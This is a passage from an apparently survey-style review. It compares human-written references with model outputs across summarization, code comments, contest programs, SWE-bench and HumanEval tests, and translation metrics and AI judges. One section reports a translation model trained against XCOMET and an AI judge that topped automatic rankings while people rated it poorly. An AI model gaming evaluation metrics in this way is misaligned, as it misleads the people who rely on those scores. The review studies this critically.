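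In every dataset, the fresh summaries outscored the models by 0.03 to 0.09 points more than the original references did. Liu and colleagues infer that the main study understates the human advantage, but differences this small, from only 24 documents per dataset, are weak evidence for that. The more useful finding is that people without special expertise outscored the models at all.

There is some reason to doubt even that. The writers had two hours per document, and the instructions for CNNSum warned that a novel might exceed 100,000 Chinese characters. Finishing one that long in two hours would mean reading more than 800 characters a minute, far above an ordinary reading speed, with no time left to write. The writers may have received shorter novels or skimmed the long ones. Some may also have broken the rule against using AI, which is hard to enforce on a crowdsourcing platform.

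### Checking facts outside the document

Liu and colleagues also tested accuracy with four automatic methods. Each method splits a summary into separate claims, searches for evidence on each one, and reports the share of claims that the evidence supports. When the evidence included both the source document and the web, the references scored higher than the models' summaries, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

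They then repeated the test with only the source document. The references still led by about 0.06 on four datasets, but on SciNews they scored 0.689, below the models' average of 0.741. A journalist explaining a research paper to the public adds background that the paper takes for granted, and all of it counts as unsupported when the summary is checked only against the paper. Once the web was available again, the SciNews references recovered to about the same level as the others.

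This partly provides the check that Maynez and colleagues skipped, because it suggests that most of what journalists add is true. But many of the references are themselves on the web. The SciNews references are published news articles, so a search for one of their claims can return the article that made it, and a mistake in the article would then appear to have support. Unless the searches excluded such pages, the web-based scores overstate the references' accuracy. Scoring against the source alone avoids this problem, and people still score higher on four datasets.

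Liu and colleagues also asked the five models to write an abstract of *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, and found eight errors. Claude named the wrong statistic for agreement between raters and counted eight linguistic measures instead of seven. Gemini misnamed a fact-checking method. A reader would be unlikely to catch these mistakes, but all eight concern details that the human abstract leaves out. A vaguer summary has fewer chances to be wrong, so comparing error counts is fair only between similarly detailed summaries.

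### Why the results differ

Differences in the documents and references probably explain most of the disagreement. The 2023 studies mainly used short texts with references that nobody had written as summaries. Liu and colleagues used long documents, and several of their references came from people who knew the subject. They divided the SciNews papers into three groups by length and compared the AI judges' scores. The human-written summaries led on informativeness by 0.18 points for the shortest papers and 0.54 for the longest. On coherence, the models were slightly ahead for the shortest papers and behind for the longest.

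If the pattern holds for texts shorter than a research paper, the human lead could disappear on a single news story. This was not tested on any of the five datasets, so the 2026 study does not contradict the 2023 results for short news. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, and there is no reason to think they have become worse at summarizing a page of news.

Pu and colleagues also counted added background as an error, whereas the 2026 raters could accept general knowledge they could verify elsewhere. The 2026 rule helps human writers, who add such material on purpose, while four of the five prompts forbade the models to add anything that was not in the source. But the rule can't explain much of the 2026 result, because the references also led on four datasets when only the source counted as evidence.

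Liu and colleagues put more weight on the form of the question. They argue that when raters give a single overall vote, as most earlier raters did, smooth writing can hide missing content. Suppose that a reference scores 5 for informativeness and 3 for coherence, a model summary scores 3 and 5, and the two are otherwise equal. Their totals are the same, but a rater who cares slightly more about coherence will always choose the model summary, and one who cares slightly more about content will always choose the reference. This trade-off is visible in separate scores but not in an overall vote, which shows only the rater's priorities. One would therefore expect raters to have steady but opposite preferences, as Zhang and colleagues' raters did.

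The argument is sound in general, but it doesn't explain the conflicting results. Liu and colleagues calculated the 66% to 90% win rates from the raters' final rankings, which are also overall votes. If overall votes generally favoured fluent models, the references should have lost these rankings too.

The order of the questions may have mattered. The 2026 raters ranked the summaries only after scoring each one on informativeness and faithfulness, so they had content in mind when they ranked them. Pu and colleagues' raters compared summaries without scoring them first. Researchers could test this directly by giving the same summaries to two groups of raters and asking only one group to score each summary before comparing them.

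Raters do not always distinguish between the dimensions they are asked to score. In a pilot, Zhang and colleagues found that their raters could not distinguish coherence or relevance from overall preference, so they dropped both questions from the comparison with freelancers. A rater who likes a summary may score it higher on every dimension. The 2026 raters did separate the dimensions to some extent, since they rated the references ahead on content but behind the two best models on coherence.

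The choice between overall and separate ratings affects training as well as evaluation. A preference pair usually records a single overall vote, so a model trained on such pairs also learns how its raters weighed fluency against content. If the raters barely noticed omissions, training will do little to correct them. Separate scores for fluency and content would let a developer favor both the fuller content of a human reference and the smoother prose of the model.

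## Audits and tests of human-written code and comments

Researchers can check code in ways they cannot check translations and summaries, because they can run a program and compare a comment with the code it describes. Programmers' comments do worse on these checks than those of language models. The results for whole programs are mixed and depend on the programming language, the difficulty of the task and the measure. The best-known audits found more fault with the tests than with the human code.

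### Comments that describe code

*Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared programmers' comments with those of six language models. The human comments were the first sentences of the documentation for 4,985 methods (named blocks of code) from open-source Java projects. The models also described each method in one sentence, and Yang and colleagues scored all the comments with two reference-free measures.

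One measure is the inconsistency rate, the share of comments that a trained classifier flags as not matching their code. The classifier learned from project histories in which programmers had changed a method. The old comment paired with the new code counted as inconsistent if the programmer had also changed the comment, and as consistent if the programmer had left it alone. The classifier flagged 15.05% of the human comments, 0.52% of GPT-4-Turbo's and at most 3.95% of any other model's.

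The classifier's ratio of 29 to 1 probably exaggerates the difference between human and model comments, because its mistakes are unlikely to affect both equally. It was right 87.21% of the time on its own test data, and its published precision and recall imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the consistent comments there. At that rate, it would have flagged about 6% of GPT-4-Turbo's comments even if all of them were correct. It flagged less than a tenth of that, so it must behave differently on model-written comments than on the ones it was tested on, probably because a model is given only the code and restates it, while a programmer may write about what the method is for. Human comments do go out of date, however, and an earlier audit that Yang and colleagues cite found 22.8% of the comments in this collection inconsistent.

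The other measure treats each comment as a search query. A search model ranks 1,000 pieces of code by how well they match the comment, and the comment's score is 1 divided by the rank of the code it was written for, so second place scores 0.5. The average of these scores, called the mean reciprocal rank, was 0.8165 for the human comments and 0.9679 for GPT-4-Turbo's.

This measure also favours comments that restate the code. The comment "Call this before opening the database" could save a colleague an hour, but it would be a poor query because it hardly describes what the method does. GPT-4-Turbo's comments were also longer (about 16 words, compared with 12), which gave the search model more to match.

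Student programmers then rated the comments on 357 of the methods from 1 to 5, without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4-Turbo's comments scored higher than the human ones by 0.69 points on naturalness and 0.67 on consistency, but by only 0.29 on usefulness. The weakest of the six models scored 0.03 points higher than the humans on usefulness. This fits the suspicion that the automatic measures undervalue what programmers put in their comments. Still, the raters did not prefer the human comments on any of the three scales, though they were not maintaining the projects and so had little need for the warnings programmers leave for colleagues.

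### Retraining on model-written comments

Yang and colleagues next tested whether better comments make better training data. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo write a new comment for each of the 2 million or so functions in CodeSearchNet, the GitHub collection. This cost about $2,000. GPT-4-Turbo would have cost ten times as much. They then pretrained CodeT5, a small code model with 220 million parameters, on the rebuilt collection and compared it with a version pretrained on the original comments. Both versions received the same fine-tuning for each task:

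| Task | Measure | Original comments | Rebuilt comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing code | Mean reciprocal rank | 0.823 | 0.905 |
| Writing Java from a description | CodeBLEU | 39.5 | 40.6 |
| Translating Java to Python | CodeBLEU | 48.3 | 52.4 |
| Translating Python to Java | CodeBLEU | 55.5 | 57.2 |
| Fixing bugs in short functions | Exact match | 21.4% | 21.2% |
| Detecting duplicate functions | F1 | 0.946 | 0.943 |

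CodeBLEU measures how closely a program resembles a reference program. F1 combines precision and recall.

The clearest gain was in describing code, the task most closely related to the change in the data. Bug fixing and duplicate detection depend on the code itself and did not improve. The gains in translation are harder to interpret because a translation can raise its CodeBLEU score by partly resembling the reference. The share of Java-to-Python translations that matched the reference exactly rose only from 2.57% to 2.60%.

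Rewriting the fine-tuning data for the task of writing Java produced a much larger gain. With new descriptions, exact matches rose from 22.0% to 29.6%, even with the original pretraining. But these descriptions are the model's input, and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them as comments on the same functions that CodeT5 had to produce, so they may have revealed more of the answer. The pretraining comparison avoids this problem, and its gains are smaller.

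The version trained only on human comments also wrote comments that scored slightly higher in the search test than the human ones (0.823 against 0.809). Like the news summarizer Pegasus, it scored above the average of the flawed references it learned to imitate.

### Bugs, complexity and design

Other references are programs that solve a problem, and most comparisons take these from programming contests. Santa Molison, Moraes and colleagues (2025), in *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, compared GPT-4o's solutions with those in APPS, a collection of 10,000 Python problems with solutions that people had posted on contest and practice sites. They checked both sets with SonarQube, a tool that looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it. It separates bugs, which could make a program fail, from code smells, which make it harder to read or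 change.

Their table of bugs is easy to misread. It gives figures as high as 87.5% for human code, which the text calls "bug rates". However, the percentages for human code and three versions of GPT-4o add up to 100, so they must be shares of all the bugs found. Here are the totals for human code and for GPT-4o without examples or fine-tuning, with the other two versions accounting for the rest:

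| Difficulty | Bugs: human | Bugs: GPT-4o | Smells: human | Smells: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 89% | 8% | 22% | 51% |
| Interview | 83% | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| Competition | 95% | 1% | 40% | 32% |

Human code accounted for most of the bugs at every difficulty level. GPT-4o's code had more than twice as many code smells as human code on introductory problems and fewer on competition problems, though only the introductory difference was statistically significant. Human competition code had the smallest proportion of issues that SonarQube graded "critical". That label can be misleading, since one "critical" issue was an import statement that loaded a whole module the program never used.

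Santa Molison and colleagues ran 15 solutions of each kind. All 15 human solutions worked, compared with 8 of GPT-4o's and 13 of those it wrote when the prompt included human solutions to the same problem. A program can therefore pass SonarQube's checks and still give the wrong answer. Correctness matters more than tidy code in a training reference, and the human solutions were clearly better on this small sample.

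Whether models write more complex code than people depends on the programming language. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *code_transformed*, compared 11 models' solutions to 200 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, with human submissions from before 2020. They measured cyclomatic complexity, which for a simple program is the number of decision points plus one, so a program with two "if" statements and one loop scores 4. Ten of the 11 models wrote less complex code than people in C and C++, but all 11 wrote more complex code in Python.

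Xu and colleagues also report fewer bugs in the models' programs, but they estimated the bugs rather than counting them. Their formula uses the number and variety of symbols in the code, so a long correct program can score worse than a short broken one. Their maintainability scores also come from formulas, and one version adds points for comments. Contestants have little reason to write comments in a program they will submit once and never revisit.

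Zhang, Wen and Tempero's *Can LLMs Produce Better Object-Oriented Designs than Human-Involved Development?* (2026) compares whole projects, which is closer to ordinary software work. Postgraduate students on a course about maintainable software had to build the board game Kalah in Java. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro were given the same task, with up to five chances to repair a failing project. Zhang and colleagues kept only projects that passed all 19 tests, so they compared only working designs.

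GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced fewer code smells per thousand lines than the students, while Gemini 3.1 Pro produced more. All three models wrote smaller programs than the students, partly because they left out structure. The rules of Kalah describe six things that could each have their own class (a unit of code that groups data with the operations on it): the game, board, players, pits, houses and stores. The typical student project from 2021 had classes for five of them, while the typical model project had two or three, even though the prompt asked for a design built around the concepts in the rules. GPT-5.4 never made a class for houses or stores.

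Zhang and colleagues call this oversimplification. The missing classes are not necessarily a defect, because a list of numbers can represent the houses well enough in a game this small. They would matter more if a later version gave houses and stores new rules. The largest class also holds a greater share of the code in the models' programs (41% to 52%) than in the 2021 student projects (31%).

Students who took the course in 2024, when AI assistants were widely available, fell between the earlier students and the models on many of these measures. Zhang and colleagues did not establish which of these students had used AI. If many had, recent code labeled as human-written is becoming a less independent standard for judging models.

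### Wrong solutions in HumanEval

HumanEval is a widely used set of 164 short Python problems, each with a human-written solution and a few tests. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) wrote new solutions to every problem and compared their behaviour with the originals'. They found defects in 18 of the original solutions (11%). Ten had faulty logic, five failed on unusual inputs such as an empty list, and three were too slow.

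In HumanEval's problem 124, the task is to write a function that checks whether a date is valid. One line of the human solution should reject a date if the month has only 30 days and the day is below 1 or above 30. But the programmer left out a pair of brackets, and Python groups "and" before "or", so the line rejects the 31st of every month, including valid dates such as 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's tests included a valid date on the 31st. Errors like this are one reason researchers clean code before fine-tuning on it.

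The weak tests had also inflated the models' scores. When Liu and colleagues raised the average number of tests per problem from about 10 to 764, GPT-4's success rate fell from 88.4% to 76.2%. GPT-4 failed on about 24% of the problems, whereas the human solutions were wrong or slow on 11%. In 2023 the human references, despite their errors, were still better on average than a leading model's programs. Newer models are probably better than the references on problems this short.

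### Tests and patches in SWE-bench

In SWE-bench, a model reads a report of a problem in a real software project and writes a patch, a set of code changes meant to fix it. The reference is the patch that the project's developers accepted, and the tests come from the same change, so the reference always passes them. Like reference-based metrics, the tests cannot show that the human patch is wrong, and they may penalize a model's patch merely for being different.

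In one task, a model must stop a date-selection tool from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The hidden test passes only if the tool returns "0-0-0", which the task description never mentions. Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that the tool already returned other invalid dates as typed. A model that handled enormous years the same way would fix the crash but fail the test.

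OpenAI screened the original tasks for such faults in 2024 and kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a later audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. That rate applies only to the audited tasks, which were more likely to be faulty because even a good model keeps failing tasks with unfair tests. The faulty tasks found in this audit make up about 16% of the full 500.

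OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The technology news site The Decoder reports that one task's description asked for one space, while the hidden test required two. The human patch had to pass that test, so the reference was wrong by the written instructions. The fault may equally lie in the description, since the developers wrote their code for colleagues rather than for a benchmark.

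In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu extended the search to every task in both benchmarks. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol whether any reasonable correct patch would fail the tests, and flagged a task only if both models answered yes. They flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public part of SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks whose status was known from other evidence, the method flagged 89% of the overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones.

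Aggarwal and Hu also had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict tests in SWE-bench Verified, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed them, and 61% passed. Some of those patches are probably wrong, because loosening a test can also let bad patches through. When Claude had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The strict tests therefore rejected many working solutions, but the share of failed patches that work is probably lower than 61%.

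These audits show that benchmark scores have understated what models can do relative to the human reference, but none measures how often the reference patches are wrong. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* They examined 77 model patches that had passed the tests but behaved differently from the human patch. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide on the other 51. In two of the four correct cases, the patches differed because the human patch contained an unrelated change. This sample gives little sign that the human patches were often at fault, although most of the disagreements remain unresolved.

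Memorization makes the comparison still harder. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human patch verbatim or nearly verbatim for at least one task in SWE-bench Verified. A model that matches the reference on such a task may have memorized the developers' patch.

### Training answers that raters called flawless

Unlike benchmark solutions, which come with tests, many training answers have only a human rater's approval. An OpenAI study, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), tested how reliable that approval is by training a model to write critiques of code. For naturally occurring errors in model-written code, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The model also identified hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless".

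Most of those answers were not code, so the result is not a count of bugs in programs, and a count in the hundreds doesn't give an error rate. The critic also reported some problems that did not exist, so someone has to check its findings. But if raters miss errors that a critic can point out, a developer can't assume that a reference is correct just because a person has approved it.

### What passing tests leaves out

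A test checks only the behaviour its writer thought of. *SWE-ABS* (2026), a project that adds stricter tests to SWE-bench, treats passing the developers' tests as necessary but not sufficient for a correct patch. Its tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%. The audits of overly strict tests show that correct patches can also fail the developers' tests, so passing them isn't always necessary. It is difficult to write stricter tests without making them overly strict too. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the SWE-ABS team had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because the tests depended on details of the human patch.

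Tests often miss whether a patch works with the rest of the project. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developers edited when they fixed the problem. Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests on patches from three AI coding tools and found that 7.8% of the patches counted as correct broke something else. Even the full set of tests can miss such damage. In one task, a geometry program gave a false error about imaginary coordinates when a certain setting was off. The human patch corrected the check, but one tool's patch disabled it whenever that setting was off, so the program accepted coordinates that really were imaginary.

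Readability doesn't affect whether code passes its tests. The Kalah projects all passed the same 19 tests, but their designs ranged from a single class to a separate class for each part of the game. These differences matter to a programmer who has to add a feature.

Security is also easy to miss, because most tests use ordinary inputs. A function that looks up customers by name can return the right records in every test and still let an attacker take over the database by typing a command in place of a name. SonarQube found no security vulnerabilities in either the human or the GPT-4o solutions to the APPS problems. This is weak evidence of how securely people or GPT-4o usually write code, since most contest programs only read some input and print an answer. A model trained against unit tests is not rewarded for secure or readable code unless someone writes tests for those qualities. A human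 reference can demonstrate them without any test, but only if the programmer took care to write it that way, and contest programmers have little reason to.

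## Scores from automatic metrics and AI judges

Translations have no equivalent of a unit test, and rating them by hand is slow, so researchers often use automatic scores to compare references with model outputs. Some of the best-known evidence against human references comes from these scores, but much of it is weaker than it looks. In half of Xu and colleagues' comparison on FLORES-200, the text they treat as a human translation is the original. At WMT in 2025, two AI judges gave a higher average score to a translation in the wrong variety of Arabic than to the human translation that annotators had ranked first.

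### Reference-based metrics

A reference-based metric measures how closely an output resembles the reference, so a correction lowers the score just as an error does. Take the German sentence *Der Zug fährt um halb acht ab*, which means that the train leaves at half past seven. The German *halb acht* is literally "half eight", so a careless translator might write "The train leaves at half past eight". Suppose this is the reference, and a simple metric doubles the number of words that two sentences share and divides by the total number of words in both:

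| Output | Correct? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The train leaves at half past eight | No | 1.00 |
| The train leaves at half past seven | Yes | 0.86 |
| The train leaves at half past nine | No | 0.86 |
| The train departs at 7:30 | Yes | 0.50 |

A translation that repeats the translator's mistake gets a perfect score. Correcting the mistake lowers the score as much as making a new one, and the correct translation with different wording gets the lowest score.

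Common metrics are more refined. BLEU counts shared sequences of words, and chrF counts shared sequences of characters. BERTScore and YiSi-1 compare numerical representations of what the words mean, so "departs" would get most of the credit for "leaves", but "seven" would still count against the output. COMET-22 is trained on human ratings and also takes the source as an input, so it could in principle lower the score for a wrong time. It still can't settle whether an output is better than its reference, because the reference would be both a text being scored and the standard for scoring it. Using a second, independent human translation as the standard would avoid this problem, but the scores would then partly depend on which text happened to share the second translator's wording.

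### Reference-free metrics

CometKiwi is a typical reference-free metric. It is a model pretrained on text in many languages, then trained to predict human ratings of translations from the source and the translation. Most of those ratings came from earlier WMT competitions. XCOMET also learned to mark errors, and it works with or without a reference. *PEAR* (Proietti, Grundkiewicz and Post) describes a metric that takes two translations of the same source and predicts which one people would rate higher and by how much.

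AI judges need no special training. A researcher prompts a general-purpose language model to look for errors in a translation and score it, usually from 0 to 100.

All these scores are predictions of what a rater would say. A trained metric can learn its raters' preferences, but it can also learn shortcuts that happen to predict ratings. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, tested for shortcuts by including two deliberately limited metrics. One scored translations without the source, so it couldn't check their accuracy, and the other used only the source, so it couldn't tell systems apart.

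Lavie and colleagues measured how well each metric reproduced people's ranking of the systems, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The metric given only the source scored 0.509, roughly the same as guessing. The 2022 version of CometKiwi, which was given both the source and the translation, scored 0.526, lower than the 0.572 for the metric given only the translation. CometKiwi's scores were therefore nearly useless for ranking systems in this test.

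The test put CometKiwi at a disadvantage, because the passages were about 100 words long and researchers have mostly validated such metrics on single sentences. Xu and colleagues scored single sentences and relied mainly on newer and much larger metrics, which had agreed well with human judgments in 2023. The result is still a good reason not to treat a reference-free score as a measurement of accuracy.

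### The FLORES comparison

Xu and colleagues had GPT-4 and their own model, ALMA, translate 2,009 FLORES sentences in each direction between English and five other languages: German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian. They scored the translations and the references with KIWI-XXL, a large version of CometKiwi, and with XCOMET.

In translation into English, ALMA scored higher than the reference on 73.24% of sentences by KIWI-XXL, and GPT-4 did so on 79.43%. Both models also had higher average scores than the references. In translation out of English, the references had the higher average by both metrics. Xu and colleagues describe the models and references as comparable in that direction and emphasize the results into English.

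The direction of translation matters because FLORES was built from sentences on English-language Wikimedia sites, which professional translators put into the other languages. When models are tested on translating into English, they are therefore translating a translation, and the reference is the original English sentence. If the translator made a mistake or translated loosely, the original no longer matches the text the models are given, and a metric that compares the two will give the original a lower score. That score may be accurate, since the original is a poor translation of the mistranslation, but it isn't evidence that people translate worse than models.

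This very probably explains "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years", the sentence about Haiti's electoral council (CEP) that Xu and colleagues count as a flawed reference. CEPR (2015), a Washington think tank, reported that the council formed in January 2015 was the fourth since Michel Martelly became president in 2011. *Haiti Elections Briefing Paper Jan. 2015* (2015), from IJDH, a group that works on justice and democracy in Haiti, reports that opponents accused Martelly of stalling elections by establishing electoral councils. "Martelly's fifth CEP" would then be the fifth council formed under his presidency.

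The Chinese translator seems to have misread the English sentence as saying that Martelly had been selected for the council five times. ALMA and GPT-4 both repeated the mistake when translating back into English. There is no record of how the translator worked, so this is an inference, but it fits the history and the way FLORES was made. It would also explain why the council's full name is missing, since an English article would normally have spelled out "CEP" in an earlier sentence. If so, the human translator's error is in the Chinese source, and the English reference is correct.

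### References that are real translations

The same paper contains a fairer test. Xu and colleagues also scored the references from WMT's 2021 and 2022 competitions, for the same five languages. WMT has used texts originally written in the source language since 2019, so these references are genuine translations in both directions. The table gives the average scores:

| Test set | Direction | KIWI-XXL: reference | KIWI-XXL: GPT-4 | XCOMET: reference | XCOMET: GPT-4 |
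|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLORES | Into English | 85.31 | 89.21 | 88.82 | 94.66 |
| FLORES | Out of English | 87.85 | 87.30 | 94.42 | 94.21 |
| WMT | Into English | 80.10 | 82.60 | 85.77 | 89.41 |
| WMT | Out of English | 83.47 | 83.83 | 92.85 | 93.23 |

By both metrics, GPT-4's lead over the references in translation into English is more than a third smaller on WMT than on FLORES. One would expect this if the reversed direction had inflated the FLORES result, although the two test sets also differ in their texts and translators. GPT-4 still leads on WMT, so direction can't be the whole explanation. By KIWI-XXL, nearly half of the remaining lead comes from German, where the reference scored 6 points below GPT-4, compared with an average of 1.6 points in the other four languages. The lead is more evenly spread across languages by XCOMET.

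For translations out of English, the scores of the references and GPT-4 are too close to show which is better. Xu and colleagues estimate that two systems must differ by at least 1.24 points on either metric before the metric's ranking matches people's 80% of the time, and none of the four differences out of English is that large. The WMT average also combines languages with very different results. On KIWI-XXL, GPT-4 scored 3.5 points higher than the Czech reference and 4.0 points lower than the Icelandic one.

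Xu and colleagues asked four bilingual speakers to rate translations of 400 Chinese sentences, but only to compare two versions of ALMA. No one in the study compared the references with other translations, so the evidence against the references comes only from the two metrics and a handful of examples.

Human ratings from the same period give some reason to doubt how the metrics ranked these references. On average, the metrics scored WMT's winning systems above the references in both directions, but people who marked errors in the 2022 translations ranked the human reference first in all three language pairs that Kim and colleagues examined. These results don't strictly conflict, because the three pairs are only part of the average and the annotators could not have rated GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

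### The system that metrics ranked first

In 2025, the WMT organisers published an automatic ranking before the human one, so readers can see how far the two diverged. For the automatic ranking, the organisers put five scores on a common scale and averaged them for most language pairs (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025, *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*). Two scores came from AI judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, which were not given the reference. Two came from trained metrics that used the reference, MetricX and XCOMET, and the fifth came from CometKiwi.

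Shy-hunyuan-MT, a model with 7 billion parameters, ranked first on the automatic metrics in every language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Human annotators rated it well in several languages, but rarely as the best. In Icelandic, they gave it 63.2, compared with 77.6 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 87.5 for the human translation. In Japanese, seven entries were ahead of it.

The likely reason is that its developers had trained it to raise its scores from XCOMET and an AI judge. This would be overoptimization. Kocmi and colleagues saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or to choose among drafts. Nobody tested the same model with and without this training, so the size of the effect is unknown. The training may well have helped overall, since Shy-hunyuan-MT was still the best of the small open systems in 10 language pairs.

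Lavie and colleagues removed the systems that might have trained on metrics and measured again how well each metric reproduced people's ranking. Agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770 for COMET-22 and hardly changed for chrF, which few developers would now train against. They advise developers not to evaluate a system with any metric that was used in training it. The advice also applies to training data. If a developer uses a metric to replace references with model outputs, a higher score on that metric afterwards is no evidence that the data improved.

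Egyptian Arabic produced the widest gap between people and metrics:

| Translation | People | AI judges (average of two) | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 78.5 | 73.0 | not published |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.0 | 81.3 | 0.534 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.6 | 82.0 | 0.552 |
| Command R7B | 3.7 | 60.9 | 0.588 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 3.2 | 75.7 | 0.658 |

Systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal language of news and official documents. The three annotators treated this as almost total failure, with a score of 3 out of 100. The score is justified because the translation is in the wrong variety and the annotators agreed closely, though it could seem harsh for a text that many Egyptians can read.

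This case shows that automatic scores can miss an error that people consider disqualifying. CometKiwi, which takes no information about the target language, scored the formal Arabic above GPT-4.1's translation. The AI judges' prompt did name the target language, yet on average they scored Shy-hunyuan-MT nearly 3 points above the human translation. (The human translation's average weights the kinds of text equally and the systems' averages weight the segments equally, but this changes the human translation's figure by less than half a point.) Even MetricX and XCOMET, which compared translations with the Egyptian reference, gave Shy-hunyuan-MT their best scores. The case is not good evidence of overoptimization, because Command R7B, a general-purpose model that the organisers added themselves, scored about as low as Shy-hunyuan-MT.

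### Whether AI judges favour their own writing

An AI judge may rate a text highly because it resembles what the judge would have written. Researchers call this self-preference when the judge scores its own outputs. The bias would distort any comparison between a model and a person.

Early evidence that AI judges favour their own answers was mixed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 chose its own answers about 10 percentage points more often than people did, and an early Claude about 25 points more often, while GPT-3.5 did not favour its own. They thought their data too limited to establish a bias. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) fine-tuned models to get better or worse at recognising their own news summaries, and found that self-preference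 rose and fell with recognition. A more recent example is Liu and colleagues' 2026 study, in which Claude Opus 4.6 gave its own summaries high ratings.

Self-preference is much harder to find in the WMT25 translation scores. In English to Czech, GPT-4.1 gave its own translations 89.7 and Gemini's 91.5. Command A gave its highest score to GPT-4.1 (84.2) and only 78.2 to itself. Comparing the two judges on the same pair of systems controls for real differences in quality. GPT-4.1 scored itself 7.2 points above Command A, and Command A put the gap at 6.0. In Egyptian Arabic, the gaps were 4.1 and 2.6. Each judge rated itself slightly higher relative to the other system than the other judge did, but by no more than 1.5 points. Even this may have another cause, since GPT-4.1 spread its Czech scores over a wider range and so would report larger gaps in general.

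A preference shared by all models would matter more for references than self-preference, and excluding a judge's ratings of its own outputs would not remove it. The Czech scores show a slight sign of such a preference. The two AI judges gave GPT-4.1 an average of 87.0 and the human translation 79.7, while the human ratings were 80.8 for GPT-4.1 and 84.5 for the human translation. However, one annotator supplied all the human ratings for Czech, so the disagreement could come from that person's taste.

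In summarization, by contrast, AI judges usually preferred the human reference, which would be very surprising if models always favoured model writing. AI judges' biases seem to vary by task, so a developer can't correct for them with a single fixed adjustment to the scores.

An AI judge's weak knowledge of a language can also look like a bias against human writing. Command A, whose developers had not optimised it for Icelandic, scored the Icelandic reference 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. The judges' average for this reference was the second lowest of the 13 they scored, but human annotators put it alone in the top group. It led the best system by about 10 points in the official results table, although the paper's text says 20. Filtering out the references with the lowest AI scores would have removed the Russian set first, which people also rated poorly, and then the excellent Icelandic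 one.

### When a reference still helps

References can mislead a metric, but Lavie and colleagues found that they still help. The clearest evidence comes from two evaluation tools that ran both with and without the reference. TASER prompts OpenAI's o3 model to assess a translation step by step, and MetricX-25 is a trained metric. The figures below cover the 14 language pairs that had references. The first pair of columns shows agreement with people's ranking of systems, and the second shows how often the tool and people agreed when comparing two translations of the same passage.

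| Tool | Systems: with reference | Systems: without | Passages: with reference | Passages: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER | 0.846 | 0.833 | 0.549 | 0.499 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.727 | 0.681 | 0.539 | 0.524 |

Old metrics did surprisingly well on single passages. YiSi-1 scored highest at 0.558, and chrF, which only counts shared character sequences, reached 0.554. GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking systems (0.849) but scored only 0.489 on passages. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain this. The outputs in the wrong language may be part of the reason, because even a fluent text in formal Arabic shares fewer character sequences with an Egyptian reference.

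The benefit of a reference depends on its quality. Lavie and colleagues compared five language pairs in which annotators had put the human translation alone in the top group with three in which it had ranked low (English to Russian, English to Chinese, and Czech to German). On the three pairs with poorer references, agreement on system rankings was about 0.15 lower for the simple reference-based metrics, but 0.14 to 0.20 higher for several AI judges that did not use references. Some of the judges' improvement probably comes from the languages, since the five pairs with good references include Icelandic, Estonian and Egyptian Arabic, which many models handle poorly, and the other three involve languages that models handle well.

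These findings offer little help in deciding whether to train on a reference or a model's output. That decision is made separately for each passage, and reference-free judges were weakest on single passages. The reference can't serve as the standard either, because it is one of the two candidates.

AI judges have improved since then. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on a family of translation models, quotes the results of WMT's 2026 evaluation task and concludes that all the evaluators based on language models clearly outperformed chrF, COMET-22 and XCOMET. In ranking translation systems, the margin was modest, with the best evaluator scoring 0.924 and chrF 0.890. But the task supplied no references written from scratch, so its results don't show how much such references would have helped.

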